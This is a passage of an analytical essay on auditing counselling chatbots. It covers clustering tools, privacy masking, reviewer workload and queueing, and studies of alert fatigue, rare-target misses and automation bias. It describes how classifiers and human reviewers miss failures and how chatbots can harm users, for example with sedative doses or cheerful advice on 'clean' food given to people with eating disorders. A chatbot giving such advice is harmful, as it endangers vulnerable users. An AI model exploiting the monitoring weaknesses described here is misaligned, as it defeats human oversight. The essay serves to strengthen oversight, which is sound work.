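Grouping conversations by topic doesn't show which ones contain failures, though. A reviewer who knows that 4,000 conversations are about insomnia still doesn't know which of them contain a sedative dose. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 conversations and 50 failures, the five failures that the software didn't flag would probably be scattered over several large groups and change none of their descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare single cases and cannot prove that something is absent.

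Clustering is more promising for failures that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic used it to find networks of accounts that were jointly producing spam, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. In counselling, a cluster might show that the chatbot gives hundreds of people with eating disorders the same cheerful advice about "clean" food, which a reviewer could pass in any single conversation.

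Clusters can also show where the flags are weak. Anthropic had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations its classifiers had flagged. The two correlated at 0.71. Clusters with high concern but few flags were likely places where the classifiers had missed something, such as translations of sexually explicit material. Because the ratings also came from a model, reviewers still have to read the conversations to decide whether the ratings or the flags were right. This would be a good way for a counselling service to choose which unflagged conversations to read first, but estimating the overall failure rate would still require a sample with known chances of selection.

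### Confidentiality as part of the design

People tell counselling chatbots things they have told nobody else, and every display feature that helps reviewers also exposes more of what users confided. A timeline shows months of a user's life, rather than the one evening in a single transcript. Deciding what to hide from reviewers therefore affects which failures an audit can find.

Reviewers may read only the conversations of users who have agreed to human review. If those make up 30,000 of a service's 100,000 conversations, a random sample of them gives no bound on the failure rate among the other 70,000, whose users may have declined because their conversations were more painful. The screen, and any report based on it, should show which group a failure rate covers.

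Masking names is the most common protection, but some ways of doing it can hide warning signs from the reviewer. Suppose a user writes in March that their brother Tom has died, and in June that they will be seeing Tom on Friday. With the names visible, the second message is alarming because it may signal suicidal intent. If the software replaces every name with "[NAME]", the message looks like an ordinary social plan. Replacing Tom with "Person 1" throughout preserves the connection without revealing his name.

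Masking places and dates raises the same problem. The name of a bridge or the anniversary of a death may be the only sign of a suicide plan, so replacing them with "[PLACE]" and "[DATE]" can remove what the reviewer needs. Software could substitute a description, such as "a bridge near the user's home", but it would have to recognise the risk to choose the right one. Reviewers therefore need a way to request the original text, with their reason recorded. Even with names masked, a detailed account of a divorce or an accident can identify someone.

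Masking conflicts with escalation, because a reviewer who sees only "Person 1" cannot contact the user in an emergency. A service can resolve this by showing the reviewer the text without the identity and letting a second member of staff look up the account after an escalation. The reviewer never learns who the user is, and the second person needs to see only as much of the conversation as the emergency requires.

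Aggregate views reveal the least about individuals. In ordinary use, Clio prompts its models to leave out private information when they summarise conversations and clusters, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and uses another model to remove clusters that still contain private details. Its makers count even information that could identify a village of 100 people as private. When they checked 5,000 conversations, they found no private data in the final clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such safeguards can fail together, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, treats such a failure as a practical threat.

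The protections also remove things an auditor would want to see. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. At that setting, a group of 40 conversations with Spanish-speaking teenagers would not appear on the map, even if the chatbot had failed in half of them. A user who had asked for the same reassurance 60 times would be missing too, because the cluster would contain a single account. A service therefore can't rely on this view to check whether small groups fare worse.

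Anthropic runs Clio differently for safety work. Those runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see the results, and a designated team reads suspicious conversations in a secure environment. A counselling service would probably need a similar division. Managers and engineers could work with aggregate views, while a few clinicians bound by professional confidentiality read individual conversations.

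## How much reviewers can read, and how well they read it

If only a few clinicians may open individual conversations, their working hours limit the whole audit. The hours they need in a month are:

hours = (conversations × minutes per conversation × readers per conversation) ÷ 60 + adjudication + follow-up

Follow-up covers contacting users and reporting faults to the engineers.

A service with 100,000 conversations a month would need about 6,670 hours of reading to review them all, assuming one reader per conversation and four minutes each. Reading only the 2% that software flags would take 133 hours, and a random sample of 600 would take 40. Someone who reads for 30 hours a week has about 130 hours a month, so the flagged conversations alone would occupy one full-time reviewer.

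Four minutes is a guess, and probably too low. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better figure. Ten licensed therapists at Headway, a large American network of mental health providers, took an average of 8.77 minutes to check each note of a patient's first appointment against a 13-item list. Checking notes is not the same as auditing conversations, but both involve reading a clinical text and answering fixed questions about it. The doctors in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues took 11 minutes for every eight exchanges of chatbot conversation.

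| | 4 minutes (assumed) | 8.77 minutes (Headway's notes) | 11 minutes (eight exchanges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 6,670 hours | 14,600 hours | 18,300 hours |
| Flagged 2,000 | 133 hours | 292 hours | 367 hours |
| Random 600 | 40 hours | 88 hours | 110 hours |

Headway's ten therapists audited 9,711 notes in four months, or about 2,430 a month, so a team of that size could just about handle the flagged queue. Clinicians who review alongside another job may review much less. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and checking criteria for judging clinical AI, or about nine hours each per month. At that pace, a 292-hour monthly queue would need 32 clinicians. At the paper's rate of $100 an hour, reviewing the queue would cost about $29,000 a month, and reading everything would cost almost $1.5 million.

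Doubling the flag rate to 4% adds another 292 hours, and so does giving every flagged conversation a second reader. The higher flag rate lets reviewers see 2,000 more conversations, while a second reader only checks the judgements on the 2,000 already flagged. Doing both raises the reading to about 1,170 hours. If two readers disagree on 10% of 2,000 conversations, and a third needs ten minutes to settle each one, that adds another 33 hours.

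Software can shorten the reading a little. When Headway began showing its auditors an AI's recommended answer to each item, the average time fell to 8.06 minutes, which would save about 24 of the 292 hours. That is far less than the 40% saving in Google's cockpit study, which compared reviewing a case with conducting a whole consultation. The number of notes in the Headway study also fell, from about 2,430 a month to about 1,340. The paper doesn't explain this drop, and nothing in it suggests that the time saved led to more audits.

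### Which conversation to open first

If a queue takes weeks to read, reviewers need to decide what to read first. They should start with the most severe flags, because a user who may be in danger needs attention sooner than one who got a clumsy reply about sleep. But if reviewers always take the most severe flag next, they may never read the mild ones.

One solution is to give each level of severity a deadline, such as an hour, a day or a week, and always open the conversation whose deadline comes first. This works until reviewers fall behind, when overdue mild flags will come before a crisis flag that arrived five minutes ago. Crisis flags therefore need their own queue, which reviewers empty before opening any other flagged conversations.

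Uncertainty is a reason to read a conversation, separate from severity. If well-calibrated software gives a conversation a 50% chance of containing a failure, the team learns more about the software from the reviewer's answer than it would at 99%. But an uncertain case isn't necessarily urgent, so a single score that combines uncertainty and severity confuses learning about the software with finding urgent cases. It is simpler to reserve a fixed share of the reviewers' hours, perhaps a tenth, for conversations that score close to the threshold.

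*QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator for the queues of content moderators on online platforms. Its rules for sending posts to reviewers take into account how many people have viewed each post, a criterion that could also be useful here. Counselling conversations are private, but the chatbot may give hundreds of users nearly the same bad answer, and reviewers should see a flag on such an answer early.

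Reviewers should read the random sample in random order, so that if they run out of time, the conversations they have read are still a random sample. If they read 600 random conversations with the riskiest first and stop after 400, they will have skipped the 200 that looked safest, and the estimated failure rate will be too high.

### When flags arrive faster than reviewers can read

A reviewer who spends 8.77 minutes on each conversation can read about 890 in a 130-hour month. If 2,000 flags arrive each month, the backlog grows by about 1,110 a month. After three months, it amounts to almost four months of work. A new flag will then wait that long if the reviewer reads in order of arrival. If the reviewer starts with the most severe flags, they will never get to most of the mild ones.

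Waits become long even before the backlog starts to grow, because flags arrive unevenly and some conversations take much longer than others. For a single reviewer and flags that arrive at random, queueing theory gives:

average wait = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2 × average reading time

Here *b* is the share of the reviewer's time that the flags take up, and *c* is the standard deviation of the reading times divided by their average. In Headway's data, *c* was about 1.1. If a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a flag would wait an average of 39 minutes of working time. The average wait rises to three working hours at 95% and 16 at 99%. Flags will therefore wait a very long time if a manager hires exactly enough people for the expected number of flags.

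Reviewers who can't keep up may start to skim, which is the worst response because the monthly count of reviewed conversations doesn't change. The service could instead raise the flagging threshold. *QUEST* simulates such changes to estimate how many jobs they would add to or remove from the queue. Another option is to keep the threshold and read a random share of the mild flags. If reviewers read 890 of 2,000, each one counts as about 2.25 flags in the estimate of the failure rate, and the team knows exactly which ones it left unread.

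### Automated triage on a youth forum

The best field study of software that sorts messages for human readers is *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019). It examines the forum of ReachOut.com, an Australian mental health service for young people, where staff and trained volunteers moderate by reading posts and replying where needed.

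The researchers trained a classifier to label each new message green, amber, red or crisis. Moderators could leave green messages to the community. Amber ones needed a reply if no other member responded, red ones needed a reply as soon as possible, and the crisis label meant that someone was at risk of harm. A sidebar listed the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator had answered.

On 280 messages that three people had labelled by hand, the classifier's F-measure (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) was 0.84 for separating green messages from the rest, but only 0.60 for separating red and crisis messages from the others. The second distinction matters less in this design, because a crisis message mistaken for amber still appears in the sidebar.

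The study compared moderators' behaviour in the four years before the launch, in a 114-day period when the tool was available without training, and in the 323 days after a training session. It had no control group.

| Software's label | Median time to reply, before | Median time to reply, after training | Share answered, before | Share answered, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 29 min | 81% | 82% |
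| Red | 2 h 10 min | 26 min | 76% | 80% |
| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 30 min | 65% | 77% |
| Green | 38 min | 33 min | 34% | 44% |

The paper reports that the share of answered amber messages fell to 60.2% after training, and suggests that moderators were following the instruction to leave such messages to the community. The 60.2% figure looks like a calculation error. Moderators answered 5,322 of the 6,955 amber messages after training, which is 76.5%. Dividing 5,322 by the 8,835 amber messages from the earlier period gives 60.2%. A rise also fits the paper's regression, in which training multiplied the odds of a reply to an amber message by 1.8.

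Replies became faster even though the moderators had more to do. Between the first and last periods, messages labelled amber, red or crisis rose from about 8.5 to 29 a day. Many new volunteers joined around the time of the training, which must have helped. But the median wait for a reply to a crisis message had its largest drop before then, from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes.

It is less clear how much of the change for crisis messages was due to the software. According to the abstract, triage made no significant contribution once moderator and community activity were taken into account, but according to the results section, its contribution was significant. Only 30 crisis messages were answered in the period without training, which is too few for a precise answer. Triage probably helped, as CMD-1 seems to have done at Cerebral. But the medians cover only messages that received a reply,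 and nearly one in five crisis messages got none from a moderator, before or after.

Milne and colleagues also worry that moderators who rely on the sidebar may stop looking elsewhere. A drop in replies to green messages hints at this. Moderators answered 34% of them before the launch and 22% while they had the tool without training, but 44% after the training. Nobody checked whether any of the green messages were urgent. If the software missed an urgent message, ordinary forum members could add it to the moderators' list themselves, but a counselling chatbot has no other members who could do this.

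### Too many false alarms

Even reviewers with enough time can lose attention. People who have seen too many false alarms respond less to new ones, which is called alert fatigue. Hospital staff show it when they dismiss drug warnings without reading them. In an audit, it would affect a reviewer who has opened so many false flags that they expect to find nothing in the next one.

The threshold affects how often reviewers go through long runs of false alarms. If 10% of flags are correct, the next 20 flags will all be false alarms about 12% of the time. If 27% are correct, as in the table of 1,000 conversations at the start, this happens 0.2% of the time.

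None of the studies described here directly measures how much attention a reviewer loses after such a run, though the experiments on rare targets below do so indirectly. A service could measure this by putting its mild flags in random order and comparing the share that reviewers confirm in the first and last hours of the working day. If they confirm 30% in the first hour and 20% in the last, and there are enough conversations, differences between the conversations can't explain the drop.

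### Missing what is rare

People overlook things more often when they rarely find them. In the best test under real working conditions, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, were slipped into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. With so few added, only about 1% of the images the radiologists saw showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where the rate was 50%.

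The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers in the session, so these seven were not especially hard to see. False alarms rose from 20% in routine work to 27% in the session, though this difference could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the session was an experiment. But if that had any effect, one would expect people to take more care with patients they believed to be real.

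Laboratory studies also find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In one experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the share missed rose from 7% when half of the displays contained a target to 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

All of these studies used images. Unlike someone searching an image, a reviewer who reads every line can't fail to look at the right spot. But part of the effect comes from people becoming less willing to call an ambiguous case positive when they expect to find nothing, and this could easily happen with a half-hidden reference to suicide.

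If reviewers also miss more failures when failures are rare, they will miss the largest share in the random sample, where failures are much rarer than among flagged conversations, and the estimated failure rate will be too low. For example, the clinicians who read 600 random Ash conversations found six (1%) with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, about the same prevalence as in the radiologists' routine work. If the clinicians had also missed 30% of such conversations, the true number would have been about nine.

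### Following the machine's label

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

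When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right. The suggestions were all correct at first, and then the experiment planted errors at a high rate, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

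NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used a task closer to an audit. The researchers asked 410 people recruited online to label quotes from community discussions by theme, and showed some of them a language model's suggested labels. Those people adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed, and the model looked more accurate when the researchers scored it against the labels it had influenced. An audit must avoid this distortion when it measures an LLM judge.

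The suggestions didn't save time either. On one set of quotes, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may be due to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Participants were more confident in their answers with suggestions, but there is no evidence that the answers were better.

Headway's auditors were trained clinicians, and they too seem to have changed their judgements. After the AI's recommendations appeared on screen, the share of items that passed rose by only about 2% on average, but individual changes ranged from −35% to +35%. The paper attributes these changes to auditors, but its charts suggest each extreme is for one auditor on one item. The large changes occurred on items where auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time. Notes passed more often than before on the patient's history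 of self-harm and less often on the treatment plan.

McLeod and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the auditors got better or worse. The AI may have found mentions of self-harm that they used to overlook, or they may have stopped checking. No independent clinician judged the notes. The study also compared two periods instead of randomly assigning auditors, so the notes may have changed too. Headway, which employs most of the authors, could settle this by having someone reread a few hundred of the notes without seeing the AI's answers.

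### Planted cases with known answers

The most thoroughly tested way to help reviewers catch rare cases is to plant more of them. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards that the image was planted. An audit could mix old or invented conversations that contain a known failure into the reviewers' queue.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted cases on students who searched for a letter among similar ones. In the experiment with eye tracking, students found 68.0% of the rare targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not increase noticeably. But in another experiment, which had two target letters, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the planted cases.

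Planting only obvious suicidal crises in an audit might not help with missed medication errors or endless reassurance. So the planted conversations need to cover every kind of failure the service worries about, including omissions.

The results are less encouraging where researchers compared planted cases with a second reader. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search the same number of artificial images under each method. Planted cases led volunteers to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and they did not convincingly get better at telling images with targets from those without. Planted cases also took more time for the same number of images. In the first experiment, volunteers took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds with a second reader.

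More false alarms may be acceptable in an audit, where a second look can remove them. The amount of extra reading depends on how common the service wants failures to seem. If a random sample of 600 conversations contains six failures, adding 60 planted failures raises the share to 10% and adds about nine hours of reading, at 8.77 minutes each. To reach the 44% that Chen and Howe used, the service would have to add about 460 instead of 60.

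Planted cases also measure how many failures reviewers miss. If reviewers find 45 of 60 planted cases, their sensitivity is about 75%, and the service can adjust its estimate of failures accordingly. A reviewer who suddenly starts missing planted cases may need a break or more training.

Known answers make a further correction possible. The field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* recruited 290 users of an app for labelling medical images to look for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the images. Some gave a yes or no, while others gave a probability. The researchers then used images with known answers to estimate by how much people understated their probabilities, and adjusted them with:

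ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + β

where *p* is the original probability and *f* the adjusted one. If α and β are both 1, for example, a probability of 40% becomes 64%.

Groups of nine people who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups of nine who gave probabilities, which were then adjusted, missed about 9%, with false alarms of around 3%. Adjusting each person's answers separately did not help, and individuals still missed around 60%. The improvement came from adjusting the group's average as well, but no counselling service will have nine clinicians read each conversation. Letting reviewers enter a probability is still worth copying, because it is easy to do and lets a reviewer who would have answered "no" show that it was a close call.

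### Second readers, shift limits and rotation

A second reviewer can catch failures that the first misses through lapses of attention. If each misses 30% of failures independently, and the service counts a failure when either marks it, together they will miss only 9%. Their errors are probably not independent, though, because two people who have both seen hundreds of harmless conversations will both expect the next one to be harmless. Becker and colleagues report that double reading reduced the misses caused by rarity in one experiment but not in another.

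Taking the majority view can even increase misses. In student experiments analysed in the same paper on labelling operations, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and groups of seven missed more. If three independent readers are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. If each reader misses 30%, the majority of three would miss about 22%, which is still far more than if either of two readers could mark a failure.

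If both readers see the AI's label first, they may both repeat its mistakes, which is another reason to hide the label until they have answered.

Rotating between flagged and random conversations has some indirect support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

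This is another reason to mix flagged and random conversations in one queue, though mixing helps reviewers stay attentive only if the flags are fairly accurate. If half the queue is flagged, 27% of the flags are correct, and the random half contains hardly any failures, about 13% of the conversations in the queue contain a failure. If 2.25% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier sampling example, the share drops to about 1%.

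A limit on daily reading hours is easy to justify, but these studies don't show what it should be. A service could set its own by measuring how many planted cases its reviewers find in each hour of reading. If they find 85% in the first two hours and 65% in the fourth, three hours a day is probably enough. Requiring a minimum time on each conversation is less promising, because a similar delay before answering didn't eliminate the effect of rarity in the search experiments.

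### The strain on reviewers

Reviewers of flagged conversations spend their days reading accounts of suicide, self-harm and abuse. At 890 flagged conversations a month, a full-time reviewer would open more than 40 every working day. Many false alarms are also painful to read, such as the one in the Spring Health pilot about the death of a loved one.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), an overview of how social media platforms find harmful content, calls the well-being of content reviewers a critical concern. It says operators may provide licensed counsellors and group therapy sessions, and may screen applicants. It doesn't test whether any of these measures help, or assess how distressed reviewers are. Screening also differs from the other two measures because it changes who does the work without making the work easier.

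Clinicians are trained to handle such material, but auditing lacks some of what makes it bearable in a clinic. A therapist who hears about abuse can respond, while an auditor may read about it three weeks later and never find out what happened to the user. Telling reviewers what happened in the cases they escalated might help, where confidentiality allows.

Some of the choices above also affect how much distressing text reviewers see. Mixing in random conversations gives them calmer material between the flagged ones. Planted crises add to the strain, which is another reason not to plant 460 of them. The overview describes software that finds the part of a video likely to break the rules, so that the reviewer needn't watch all of it. Highlighting parts of a transcript could similarly reduce how much reviewers read, but they might miss failures, as described earlier. When a service changes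 the reviewers' work, it should therefore measure their distress as well as missed failures.

### Is a human reviewer a dependable safeguard?

Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue against relying on doctors to check the work of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Companies often cite human checks like these in response to worries about AI. The scribes' drafts are usually good, so doctors come to trust them and check them less carefully. Omissions and small shifts in meaning are hard to notice in fluent text. Employers who bought the software to save time may also expect quick checks. The doctor remains responsible for errors that these working conditions make hard to find.

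Preston and colleagues add that neither training nor accountability seems to eliminate over-reliance on automation. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but the physicians with 20 hours of AI training and Headway's carefully selected auditors fit this claim well. They accept that review often succeeds, but object that many successful checks don't make it dependable.

There is good evidence that human readers are useful. The radiologists still found 70% of the cancers in routine work, and the moderators at ReachOut.com answered crisis messages sooner once software had sorted them. But reviewers may miss some of the failures that the software flags. In the table of 1,000 conversations, the software flagged 18 of 20 failures. If reviewers recognised 88% of those, as the radiologists did in their experimental session, they would confirm about 16. At the 70% from routine work,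 they would confirm fewer than 13. The audit's sensitivity would then be 63%, compared with 90% if reviewers recognised every flagged failure.

How much missed failures matter depends on what the service promises. A service can estimate its failure rate with reviewers who miss 30% of failures, as long as it knows that figure and corrects for it. But the correction doesn't help a user whose conversation a reviewer misjudged, so a service that tells users or regulators that clinicians check every flagged conversation is claiming more than such reviewers can deliver.

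Review records can show when reviewers aren't properly checking conversations. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 3,000-word conversation takes more than 12 minutes to read. Reviewers who regularly close such conversations within three minutes aren't reading them in full. If reviewers agree with 99% of the software's labels, either the software is excellent or they are accepting its labels without checking them. Planting a few dozen conversations with deliberately wrong labels would show which.
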